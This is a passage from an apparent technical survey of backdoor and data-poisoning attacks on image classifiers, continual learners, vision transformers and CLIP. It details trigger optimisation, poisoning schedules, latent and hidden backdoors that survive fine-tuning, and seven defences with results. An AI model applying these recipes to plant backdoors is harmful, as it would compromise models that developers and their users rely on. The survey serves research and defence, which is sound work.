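| Poisoned images, which look like the target class | near (2, 1.5) | Target label |
| Source images with the trigger | near (2, 1.5) | Not in the set |

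Without poison, the line x₂ = x₁ leaves the widest gap between the two classes. A triggered source image at (2, 1.5) lies below that line, so the network still labels it correctly, although the image is much closer to the line than an ordinary source image.

With poison, the last layer has to put the points near (2, 1.5) on the same side as those near (0, 2). The line with the widest gap is now x₂ = 0.75, halfway between (2, 0) and (2, 1.5). Ordinary source images are still below the line and ordinary target-class images are still above it, so clean accuracy doesn't change. But triggered source images are now above the line and receive the target label, even though the network was never trained on one.

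The attack depends on the trigger moving the features far. If it moved them only to (2, 0.1), the line would have to pass between 0 and 0.1, and some ordinary source images would end up on the wrong side. This fits the experiments, in which larger patches worked better. In images of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack success rate was 37% with a patch 15 pixels wide, 56% with a 30-pixel patch and 88% with a 60-pixel patch.

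These figures come from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fine-tuned to distinguish pairs of ImageNet classes. The fine-tuning set had 800 clean images of each class plus 100 poisoned images in total, an injection rate of about 6%. With the 30-pixel patch, accuracy on clean images was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% for a model fine-tuned without poison.

Saha and colleagues also ran the *BadNets* attack in the same setting, with visible patches and false labels. Hiding the trigger made little difference:

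| Poisoned images added | Success rate, hidden trigger | Success rate, *BadNets* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 45% |
| 100 | 56% | 58% |
| 200 | 70% | 73% |
| 400 | 79% | 78% |

Both attacks needed a far higher injection rate than *BadNets* did in Turner and colleagues' from-scratch experiments, where 0.15% was enough. The datasets and patches differ, but frozen features are probably part of the reason, because training can't adapt them to detect the patch as it can in a network trained from scratch. The attack can use only the way the existing features already respond to the patch.

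The attack became harder with more classes. In a 20-class classifier, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 69% when the attacker chose one source class, but only 31% when the trigger had to work on images of every other class. Saha and colleagues think a small set of poisoned images can't represent such varied source images. In a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the success rate for a single source class was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000 poisoned images.

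### When the victim retrains the features

If the victim trains all the weights, φ changes and the attacker's calculations no longer hold. In the two-feature example, the network can still reduce its loss on the poisoned images by moving the line to x₂ = 0.75, but it can also change φ so that these images, which look like ordinary members of the target class, get features near (0, 2) like the others. It can do this without moving the features of the triggered source images, because nothing visible links the two groups. In that case, the line stays at x₂ = x₁, the triggered source images stay below it, and the attack fails.

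Shafahi and colleagues pretrained a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and altered an image of a frog so that its features matched those of an airplane image. They then trained every layer for ten epochs with the altered image in the data. Afterwards, the image's features were back among those of other frogs, and the network still classified the airplane correctly. The decision boundary had barely moved, whereas in the experiment with frozen features it had rotated by 23 degrees on average.

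For the attack to work, the poisoned images needed something visible in common, so the attacker blended the chosen test image into 50 different base images at 30% opacity before optimising them. The network then classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes relabelled as frogs, the rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for the 50 that the network had classified with the least confidence.

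Saha and colleagues tested their backdoor when the victim retrained some of the model's layers, but not all of them. They computed the poison from the features of the last convolutional layer and kept all the convolutional layers frozen. The success rate was about 50% when the victim retrained only the final layer, and 35% when the victim retrained all three layers above the convolutional ones. With full fine-tuning, the success rate would probably be below 35%, because the features used to compute the poison would also change.

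An attack that uses a visible patch and a false label doesn't have this problem, because when all the weights can change, the network can learn to detect the patch, just as it does when it trains from scratch. Fine-tuning the whole model therefore makes hidden-trigger attacks harder but may make the visible-patch attack, the simplest kind, easier.

### One poisoned batch in a stream

Some developers keep updating a model on new images after they have deployed it. The attacker can then add poison to batches as they arrive, and the same two-feature network shows what one batch does. Suppose the last layer computes

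s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where p is the probability of the target label. The weights start at (−2, 2), which puts the boundary at x₂ = x₁. One update is

w ← w + β × the average of (y − p)(x₁, x₂) over the batch

where y is 1 for images with the target label and 0 for the others. A batch arrives with ten images, two of them poisoned:

| Images in the batch | y | p | (y − p)(x₁, x₂) for each image |
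|---|---|---|---|
| Four source images at (2, 0) | 0 | 0.018 | (−0.036, 0) |
| Four target-class images at (0, 2) | 1 | 0.982 | (0, 0.036) |
| Two poisoned images at (2, 1.5) | 1 | 0.269 | (1.462, 1.097) |

The network already classifies the clean images well, so the two poisoned images determine nearly the whole step. With β = 1, the weights move to about (−1.72, 2.23). For a triggered source image, the probability of the target label rises from 27% to 48%. A second batch with the same mix raises it to 63%, so the backdoor works after four poisoned images. For an ordinary source image, the probability rises only from 1.8% to 4.4%, and its predicted label doesn't change.

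A real developer would use much smaller steps, so the attacker would need more batches. If the developer updates all the weights, φ changes from one batch to the next, but an attacker who can see the current model can recompute the poison each time. An attacker who poisons a fixed fine-tuning set can't do this.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The best time to inject poison depends on when the attacker needs the model to misbehave. Wang and Chaudhuri write the two objectives as

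semi-online: maximise g(w_T)

fully-online: maximise g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_T)

where w_t is the model after step t and g measures how well it serves the attacker. The semi-online objective fits a developer who trains on a stream and then deploys the result, and the fully-online one fits a system that people use while it learns. Wang and Chaudhuri used the model's error rate as g, but for a backdoor it could be the attack success rate.

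These attackers know the whole stream in advance, whereas the fully-online attacker in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* must choose each poisoned sample without knowing what the victim will train on next.

Wang and Chaudhuri started from a classifier that they had already trained on separate data, then updated it on a stream of 400 examples. Their search for the most damaging positions gave different answers depending on how the length of the training steps changed over time:

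| Step length | Best positions for the final model | Best positions for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Falls quickly, in proportion to 1/t | Start | Start |
| Falls slowly, in proportion to 1/√t | End | Start, or spread out |
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |

Poisoned samples seen late in the update have little effect if the step length falls quickly, for example to a hundredth of its initial value by the hundredth step. If the step length falls more slowly and is still a tenth of its initial value at that point, poisoned samples near the end can strongly affect the final model, and few clean examples remain to counteract them.

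Teach-and-Reinforce was generally the most effective method for the fully-online objective. It inserts some of the poisoned samples at the start and spreads the rest evenly over the stream. A backdoor attacker might similarly use an initial burst of poisoned samples to plant the backdoor and occasional later ones to maintain it, but these experiments used linear classifiers and measured only accuracy.

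*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* also has a theoretical result that may matter for frozen features. It covers a two-class linear classifier whose owner rejects only inputs of unusually large magnitude. A semi-online attacker can bring the weights as close as they like to a chosen target, and the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For example, if each sample closed 10% of the remaining gap, 44 samples would close 99% of the original gap.

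The last layer of a network with frozen features is also a linear classifier, so the attacker could choose weights that contain a backdoor. However, the proof lets the attacker choose input vectors freely, whereas someone attacking an image classifier would have to find real images that produce the right features. The paper also shows that if someone else labels the samples, there are some sets of weights the attacker cannot produce, however many samples they add.

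### Timing, dose and stopping

When a model is trained from scratch, shuffling spreads the poisoned images thinly across batches. With an injection rate of 1% and shuffled batches of 100 images, about 37% of batches contain no poisoned images, and very few contain more than four. When a pretrained model is updated on a stream of data, an attacker who controls enough of the incoming data can put 20 poisoned images into one batch and none into the next.

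Some attacks depend on this control. Shafahi and colleagues criticise an earlier targeted attack by Suciu and others as unrealistic because poison has to fill at least 12.5% of every mini-batch. That requirement would be more realistic for an attacker who supplies an eighth of a live data stream.

If the model is in public use, the attacker can also submit a triggered image after each update and stop sending poison once the model returns the target label. This saves samples and leaves fewer for the owner to find. Liao and colleagues also rely on being able to stop in their online experiments, where they inject poison while a pretrained model is being updated. A successful test does not show how soon the backdoor will fade after the attacker stops.

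*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) formally models the timing and size of poisoning attacks. An attacker can poison K tasks in a sequence of T, with a budget M for each attack. The attack is "infrequent" if K stays fixed as T grows, and "frequent" if K grows in proportion to T. This strong attacker knows both the model's current state and its data.

A real attacker may have much less freedom. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), which studies data poisoning more generally, the attacker can access the data stream only once and can't see the model. If a developer collects a month of new images, shuffles them and then fine-tunes, the stream is a series of small fixed datasets, so the attacker can choose which month to poison but not which batch.

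The victim's own training method can also increase how often the model trains on poisoned samples. Some continual learners store old samples and mix them into later updates to prevent forgetting. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) points out that a poisoned sample in this memory is reused repeatedly, so the attacker needs to inject it only once. An attacker might even try to influence which samples the system stores.

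### Accumulative poisoning

Pang and colleagues show how much an attacker could gain from seeing the model at every step, although their attack reduces accuracy and doesn't plant a backdoor. The approximation behind *Sleeper Agent* also applies here, with the loss on a separate set of validation images replacing the loss on triggered images. One update lowers the validation loss by roughly β (g · g_val), where g is the gradient on the batch and g_val is the gradient on the validation images. The two gradients normally point in similar directions, so g · g_val is positive and the validation loss falls. The attacker alters a series of earlier batches to move the weights to a point where g · g_val is strongly negative for one later batch. Training on that batch can then greatly reduce accuracy, even if every image in it is clean.

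The attacker has to avoid attention during this preparation, and so balances two aims when altering each batch. The altered batch's gradient should stay close to that of the clean batch, to preserve accuracy, and the altered batch should make the later batch more harmful.

The fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% comes from the team's experiments on federated learning, in which many devices send weight updates to a central server and the attacker can alter those updates directly. An attacker who could alter only images did much less damage. The largest falls in one step were about 12 percentage points. One of these, from 81.3% to 69.4%, occurred with pixel changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range and a higher momentum, a training setting that someone who supplies only samples can't change. At the normal momentum, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.1%. Without the preparation, a poisoned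 final batch with the same limit on pixel changes lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

An attacker who saw the real weights at every step could in principle use the same approximation to plant a backdoor, without guessing the gradients from a surrogate. Pang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't test this.

### False memories in continual learners

In continual learning, an attacker can use a new task to plant a backdoor that affects an old one. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) trained models on five tasks in a row and poisoned only the last. They then put the trigger on test images from the first task, which the models had learned from clean data. They call the resulting errors "false memory."

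One set of experiments used MNIST digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. The trigger was a five-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image, whose brightness was raised from 0 to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, too little for a person to see. The attacker added it to 1% of the last task's training images and labelled them all "0". For a method called elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the first task fell from 88% to 10% when the test images contained the trigger, about what the network would get by classifying every digit as "0". Accuracy on the other four tasks, tested without the trigger, didn't change.

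Elastic weight consolidation is supposed to protect old knowledge. It minimises

loss on the current task + λ Σ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks, and Iᵢ measures how important that weight was for them. Changing an important weight therefore carries a high penalty. This protects accuracy on ordinary images from the old tasks, but the backdoor doesn't have to reduce that accuracy. The network can probably learn to detect the frame using weights that mattered little before.

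Generative replay, another method, uses a second network to produce imitations of old training images and mixes them into the new data. Umer and Polikar's version gives the current task a weight of 1/T after T tasks, so in the fifth task the current data counts for a fifth of the loss. The poison is 1% of that data and counts for roughly 0.2% of the loss. It still cut first-task accuracy from 95% to 11% when the trigger was present. The replayed images don't contain the trigger frame, so they help preserve clean accuracy but don't teach the network to ignore the frame.

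On CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes each, the attack success rate was 99% for generative replay and 100% for a variant of it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but for replay methods they do need some images from the first task, because the attack adds the trigger to these and hides them among the last task's data.

These results show that poisoning a later task can compromise an earlier one, but they don't show that the attack affects only the first task. Umer and Polikar put the trigger only on first-task test images, and it may well work on images from other tasks too. They also added the poisoned samples during the last task, so no later training could weaken the backdoor.

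*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) uses a similar threat model, in which the attacker corrupts a small part of a task's training data. The victim no longer has the data from earlier tasks, so they can't retrain from a clean copy.

### Pretrained vision transformers

A developer can adapt a pretrained vision transformer by training all its weights, or by freezing them and training a small added part. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) reviews backdoor attacks on both methods. According to the paper, attacks that retrain the whole transformer, such as BadViT and TrojViT, damage the pretrained weights and badly reduce accuracy on clean images, especially when the classes differ only in fine details. These attacks also often leave visible traces in the model's attention, which makes them easier to detect.

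Newer attacks leave the original weights unchanged and plant the backdoor in added parts, such as adapters or prompts. A prompt here is a short list of learned numbers that the transformer processes together with the image. One such attack, SWARM, adds a "switch token" that turns the backdoor on or off. SWARM requires more than poisoned samples, because someone has to insert the token into the model's input.

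*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) describes an attack that works through poisoned samples alone. The victim uses prompt-based continual learning, keeping the pretrained transformer frozen and training a pool of prompts together with a classification layer. For each image, the system selects the prompts whose keys best match the image's features. Different suppliers provide the data for different classes, and the attacker is one of these suppliers. The attacker can't see the model, has only the images of one class, and can't give them false labels.

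The attack teaches the system to select the wrong prompts for any image with the trigger, a faint pattern δ that the attacker adds to the pixels. The attacker prepares it as follows:

1. Train surrogate prompts on the attacker's own class and some public images.
2. Adjust δ so that the surrogate strongly associates it with the attacker's class, which is the target label.
3. Train the surrogate further on new public images, as the victim will do with new tasks, and keep adjusting δ as the prompts change.
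4. Add the finished trigger to a small share of the attacker's images and hand them over with their correct labels.

The third step matters because the trigger has to work on a model that keeps changing. Unlike Pang and colleagues' attacker, this attacker can't watch the changes, and so simulates them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on CUB200, 200 classes of bird photographs that the victim's model learned in five stages. The attacker supplied one class in the first stage. Across four versions of prompt-based learning, the attack success rate was at least 99.9%, and clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of a model trained without poison. The surrogate's public images came from CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which are general image collections, so the attacker didn't need data similar to the victim's. A simpler attack, without the third step and with a standard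 loss function, succeeded between 10% and 58% of the time.

Such high success rates could also occur without a backdoor if the optimised trigger acts as an adversarial perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues found this when they optimised the trigger with the standard loss. Clean models consistently gave triggered images the target label, so the researchers switched to a loss that scores each class separately. This loss stops the optimisation from pushing the target label's score far above the rest, and clean models then gave more balanced scores.

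## How does a backdoor get into a pretrained model before others download it?

An attacker can backdoor a pretrained model either by altering the model and passing it on (checkpoint tampering) or by poisoning the data that an honest developer uses for pretraining.

An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint has full control of the weights, but only until release. The victim will usually replace the last layer, may want classes the original model never had, and may retrain every layer on clean images. Much of the research is therefore about making a backdoor survive the victim's fine-tuning.

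### From American to Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues ran an early test of this with one of their backdoored networks for American road signs. A victim downloads the network and turns it into a classifier for Swedish signs. The Swedish data has five classes instead of three, so the victim enlarges the last layer, retrains the top three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images, and keeps the convolutional layers as they are. The average accuracy of the Swedish network depended on which American network the victim had started from:

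| American network | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

When the backdoor was not strengthened, the trigger lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a network built on a model without the backdoor. On signs without the trigger, the Swedish network was slightly more accurate than the other network, so testing it on ordinary signs would not have revealed the backdoor.

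Before publishing the network, the attacker strengthens the backdoor by multiplying the incoming weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 25%, which matches the version with these weights multiplied by 20. That version classified 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 70.2% for the honest network. It was also 4.4 points less accurate than the honest network on clean signs, which raises the risk of detection.

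The attack made the Swedish network less accurate but didn't make it give a label of the attacker's choice. The way the victim retrains the upper layers probably explains this. The gradient for a weight v that connects a trigger neuron to the next layer is the neuron's output a multiplied by an error term. On clean images a is close to zero, so training barely moves v from its random starting value. When the trigger appears, a becomes large, and v·a shifts the scores in an arbitrary direction. Scaling up the neuron's incoming weights makes the shift larger. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that the trigger neurons were not completely inactive on ordinary signs.

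### Model repositories

Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained image models, which listed 39 models in 2017. An attacker could edit its wiki to add a backdoored model or to point an existing entry at one, and could include a hash that matched the backdoored file. An attacker who broke into the server that stored the weights could replace the file there. The new file would not match the listed hash, but users who downloaded it by hand might not check.

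Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a hash. For a model called Network in Network, the published hash didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The team suspects the model's author updated the file but forgot to update the hash. A tampered model could have spread beyond users of Caffe, because conversion scripts existed for TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks.

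BadNets recommended that repositories require digital signatures, which show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, or against an honest one who trained on poisoned data.

Harmful code in a model file is a separate danger from backdoored weights. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the model, and this code can do damage whatever the network has learned. A backdoored classifier doesn't need such code, because the backdoor is in its weights, which are ordinary numbers. A scanner that looks only for harmful code will therefore miss it, and a count of malicious files on a public hub doesn't measure how many classifiers are backdoored. Gu and colleagues' review found careless record-keeping but no attack. Researchers made all the backdoored models in the experiments described here, so the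 experiments show what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen.

### Adding a backdoor without the training data

Someone who downloads a face recognition model usually gets the weights but not the private photographs used to train it. Fine-tuning the model on a few patched images could plant a backdoor, but it might also erase much of what the model had learned.

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Yingqi Liu and others, describes an attack that doesn't require the original training data. The attacker uses the model to create replacement data by computing, for each class, images that the network assigns to that class. The attacker then retrains the network on these images with and without a trigger. The trigger is designed to activate certain neurons strongly, so less data is needed to link it to the target label.

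*A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) cites results for VGGFace, a face recognition network. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell 3.7 percentage points to 75.4%. Generating the replacement images took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days.

Lv and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to generate images at all, because unrelated ones will do. The attacker collects these substitute images from other datasets or the internet, adds the trigger to some of them, and trains a copy of the model to minimise

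Σ L(f′(x), f(x)) + λ Σ L(f′(T(x)), t)

where f is the original model, f′ is the attacker's copy, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the copy's scores close to the original's on images without the trigger. A photograph of a face has no correct label in a classifier for road signs, but the original still gives it a score for every class, and the copy has to reproduce those scores. This preserves most of the original's behaviour without any labelled data. The second term teaches the copy to give the target label to anything with the trigger.

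A fixed λ didn't work well, because a high value ruined accuracy and a low one left the backdoor too weak. Lv and colleagues therefore adjust it after each round of training:

λ ← λ + 0.05 (P₀ − P₁)

P₀ measures how similar the two models' scores are, and P₁ is the attack success rate. Both are computed on substitute images held back from training. If P₀ is 0.99 but P₁ is only 0.40, λ rises by about 0.03 and the next round puts more weight on the backdoor.

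The attacker also saves time by retraining only the later layers and by discarding substitute images that closely resemble others. Discarding images cut the average injection time from 78 hours to 1.4 hours. The results for image classifiers were:

| Victim's task | Substitute images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | General photographs (CIFAR-100) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
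| Face recognition (VGGFace) | Other faces | 79.1% | 77.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, without images that are also in CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 89.4% | 99.7% |

On ImageNet, substitute images, each made by pasting four faces into one picture, were enough to backdoor a vision transformer. The attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Lv and colleagues backdoored VGGFace in 14 minutes with a success rate of 96.9%, using the same trigger and share of poisoned images as *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They couldn't reproduce the older attack's results on their own computer and used its published times, so the speed comparison is only rough. Even so, an attacker no longer needs days of computation or any of the original data.

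In Lv and colleagues' scenario, the victim deploys the downloaded model unchanged. The attacker changes only the later layers, so a victim who replaced and retrained those layers would probably remove much of the backdoor.

### Latent backdoors and frozen layers

A face recognition company might take a pretrained model that recognises celebrities and fine-tune it to recognise a client's employees. An attacker who wants to pass as one of those employees can't plant an ordinary backdoor in the celebrity model, because the model has no label for that person. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) link the trigger to the employee's features instead of a label. They call this a latent backdoor because it does nothing until a victim adds that employee as a class.

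The attack has five steps:

1. Replace the model's last layer and train it on a few images of the target person and many images of other people.
2. Compute a trigger that gives any image features similar to the target person's at a chosen layer k.
3. Adjust the weights to make those features more similar still.
4. Put the original last layer back, which removes the target label.
5. Publish the model, with the advice to freeze at least the first k layers during fine-tuning.

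In the third step, the loss for each image is

L(f(x), y) + λ ‖φₖ(T(x)) − c‖²

where φₖ(x) stands for the features of x at layer k and c is the average of those features over the target person's images. The first term keeps the model accurate. The second moves the features of every triggered image towards c.

The two-feature network used earlier for the hidden-trigger attack shows why this works. Suppose the target person's images have features near (0, 2) and everyone else's are near (2, 0). The attacker trains the early layers to move any image with the trigger to (0, 2). The victim then uses their own clean data to fit a line between the classes. The line has to put (0, 2) on the target person's side for the model to recognise that person, so any image with the trigger falls on that side too. The hidden-trigger attack instead keeps the features fixed and uses poisoned samples to move the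 line.

Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using at most 50 images of the target class:

| Victim's task | Layers frozen | Attack success rate | Success rate with one target image | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy from an honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American road signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
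| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues describe the accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of a model without the backdoor, which is fair for three of the tasks. For faces, accuracy was more than five points lower, a gap that a victim could notice by trying a second pretrained model. The trigger also had to be optimised, since randomly generated patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time in the road-sign test.

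The attack also worked with images from realistic sources. When the target images were smartphone photographs of stop signs, it succeeded every time against a model fine-tuned on a separate set of American signs. In another test, the attacker wanted to control how a future face recognition system would treat a president who hadn't yet been elected, so they planted backdoors for several politicians at once. The success rate was close to 100% with up to three politicians and 60% with nine.

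Scanning the published model's labels can't reveal the backdoor, because the target label isn't among them. The victim's fine-tuning data is clean, so inspecting it won't reveal the backdoor either.

The backdoor only works if the victim leaves the first k layers unchanged. In the face recognition test, Yao and colleagues planted it at layer 14 of 16, and the attack success rate fell to 0% when the victim fine-tuned any earlier layer. However, training more layers on the same small dataset also lowered clean accuracy, so a victim without much data had a reason to follow the attacker's advice. The advice would also have looked normal, since tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time recommended training only the last layer.

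### Surviving full fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor designed to survive when the victim trains every layer. The attacker plants it in a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, and then suppresses it so that it reappears only after fine-tuning. The attacker can't see the victim's data and has to guess the type of task and the target class. The attacker also needs a small surrogate dataset for that task. For example, someone expecting a hospital to build a pneumonia detector could collect public chest X-rays.

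The first stage designs the trigger. The attacker makes ten fine-tuned copies of the clean model with the surrogate data, to imitate what the victim might do. The attacker then looks for a faint pattern, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, that minimises

−log(1 − p₀) + 2 × the average of −log pₖ over the copies

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the target label on a triggered image, and pₖ is the probability from copy k. The first term penalises a trigger that already works on the original model. It is about 0.01 when p₀ is 1% and 2.3 when p₀ is 90%. The second term is small only when the fine-tuned copies give the target label a high probability. Using several copies matters because a trigger designed for just one often fails on the victim's model. Most of the benefit comes from the first five.

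In the second stage, the attacker trains the encoder on the surrogate data, with the trigger and a false label on 5% of the images. The loss has four terms:

- The clean loss teaches the encoder the task that the attacker expects the victim to have.
- The poison loss teaches it to give the target label to triggered images.
- A distillation loss keeps its outputs close to the original model's, so that it still works on the data it was first trained on.
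- A weight penalty, ‖θ − θ₀‖², keeps its weights θ close to the original weights θ₀.

The third stage hides the backdoor. The attacker keeps the other three terms but replaces the poison loss with

max(0, 2 + z_t − z_other)

where z_t is the score for the target label on a triggered image and z_other is the highest score for any other label. If the target label scores 5 and the best alternative scores 3, the penalty is 4. The penalty falls to zero once the alternative is ahead by at least 2. Training therefore stops the trigger from working, but doesn't require the network to unlearn everything it knows about the trigger.

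One experiment used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs, with "parking lot" as the target label. The attack success rate was 99.5% after the second stage, 0.01% after the third, and 87.1% after the victim fine-tuned every layer on clean RESISC images. A latent backdoor in the same test succeeded 2.3% of the time after fine-tuning, which is about chance for RESISC's 45 classes.

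*Poison-then-Hide* doesn't fully explain why clean training brings the backdoor back. Its mathematical appendix shows that the trigger will work if the victim's weights end up close enough to those of a simulated copy on which the trigger works by a wide margin. Experiments suggest that the clean loss is important, because encoders that had learned the expected task better before the hiding stage tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. The proposed reason is that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the real task, and the victim's training preserves those features.

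The problem that Nguyen and colleagues found with optimised triggers may arise here too. The attacker designs the trigger on fine-tuned copies of a clean model, so the trigger might work partly as an adversarial perturbation. Trying the same trigger on a model that a victim fine-tuned from an untampered encoder would test this, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

Another experiment suggests that the planted backdoor does matter. The attacker put the trigger on 919 surrogate images with false labels. When the victim's fine-tuning data included correctly labeled clean copies of all 919, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 83.6%. A trigger that worked purely as an adversarial perturbation would probably have kept some of its effect.

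### A stricter measure of success

The usual attack success rate counts images that already belong to the target class, which can be very misleading when there are only two classes. *Poison-then-Hide* therefore also reports a flip rate:

flip rate = images that the trigger switches to the target label / all images whose true label is not the target

The flip rate counts an image as switched only if the model gave it a different label before the attacker added the trigger. If a test set has 50 images with tumours and 50 without, and the target label is "no tumour", a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger has an attack success rate of 50% but a flip rate of 0%. The latent backdoor had nearly the same result in one test on tumour images, with an attack success rate of 57% and a flip rate of 1.9%.

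One test used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. The victim fine-tuned the model on images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth. In a second test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with RESISC images, but the victim fine-tuned on UC Merced. Both are sets of aerial photographs with a parking lot class. The encoders were a ResNet-50; CLIP, which learns from images and their captions; and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

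| Encoder | Victim's data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Flip rate | Best flip rate of an earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 88.0% | 91.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | UC Merced | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP | UC Merced | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | Camelyon17 | 99.3% | 71.5% | 40.5% | 23.2% |
| DINOv2 | UC Merced | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

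On UC Merced, the new attack succeeded far more often than earlier ones. Its lead on Camelyon17 with a ResNet-50 was modest given that both flip rates varied by more than ten points between runs. On photographs of house numbers, it did about as well as two earlier attacks, succeeding 54.1% of the time compared with 53.8% for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.3% for FAB. However, FAB was much easier to find because its trigger already worked 99.9% of the time on the encoder as published.

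A large amount of clean data didn't remove the backdoor. In the house-number experiment, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time when the victim had about 200 times as many images as the attacker. The attack was equally successful in a single run with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

The attack failed when the attacker guessed the victim's task wrongly. An encoder prepared for house numbers had a flip rate of 45% when the victim fine-tuned it on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned it on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both datasets contain the same ten digits, so the attacker needs images that look fairly similar to the victim's as well as the right labels.

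### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

The paper tests seven defences, all on models fine-tuned for RESISC or on the encoders behind them:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class | Flagged none of five published encoders and one of five fine-tuned models, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Searches for a small pattern that gives every image similar features | Flagged none |
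| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that clean images barely activate | 60% attack success when the victim pruned the encoder and then fine-tuned it |
| MIMIC | Trains the suspect encoder to imitate a clean one | Attack success below 4%, but as high as 47% after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects images that a separate network reconstructs badly | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model to ignore it | 81.5% attack success after more fine-tuning |
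| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger and uses it to repair the model | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut attack success to 2.2%, with 95.1% clean accuracy |

Several of these defences seemed to work until someone trained the model again. For example, when the victim pruned a model after fine-tuning it, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy also fell from 93% to 62%. More training on clean images restored the accuracy and raised the attack success rate to 48%. A defender who tests the model right after a repair could conclude too early that the backdoor is gone.

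The defense MIMIC worked best with a truly clean reference encoder, but a defender who has one could fine-tune that encoder instead. With a more realistic reference, a pruned version of the suspect encoder, the backdoor came back more strongly.

CLIP-Inspector was the only clear success. It was designed for users who adapt CLIP by training only a prompt, so *Poison-then-Hide* had to modify it for full fine-tuning. It doesn't work on the other encoders.

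### Poisoning an honest developer's pretraining data

An attacker can also poison the data that an honest developer will use for pretraining, instead of modifying the model directly. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies this attack on models such as CLIP, whose developers collect millions of captioned images from the internet without checking them by hand.

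CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image a into a list of numbers f(a), and the other turns a caption b into a list g(b) of the same length. Training makes f(a) and g(b) more similar when the image and caption belong together, and less similar when they don't. The finished model can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the description whose list is most similar to the image's.

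The attacker uses captions because there are no class labels to falsify. To make "basketball" the target label, the attacker puts a small patch on many different images and pairs each with a caption that mentions basketball. These captions can come from a simple text search of the training data, though some will be about something else, such as a basketball hoop.

The captions in the poisoned pairs need to vary. Training can make a patched image match its caption by changing either the image encoder f or the text encoder g, and the attacker needs it to change f. If every poisoned pair had the same caption, training could instead change g, moving that caption's embedding towards those of the patched images. With many different captions about basketball, the model more easily learns to associate the patch with basketball.

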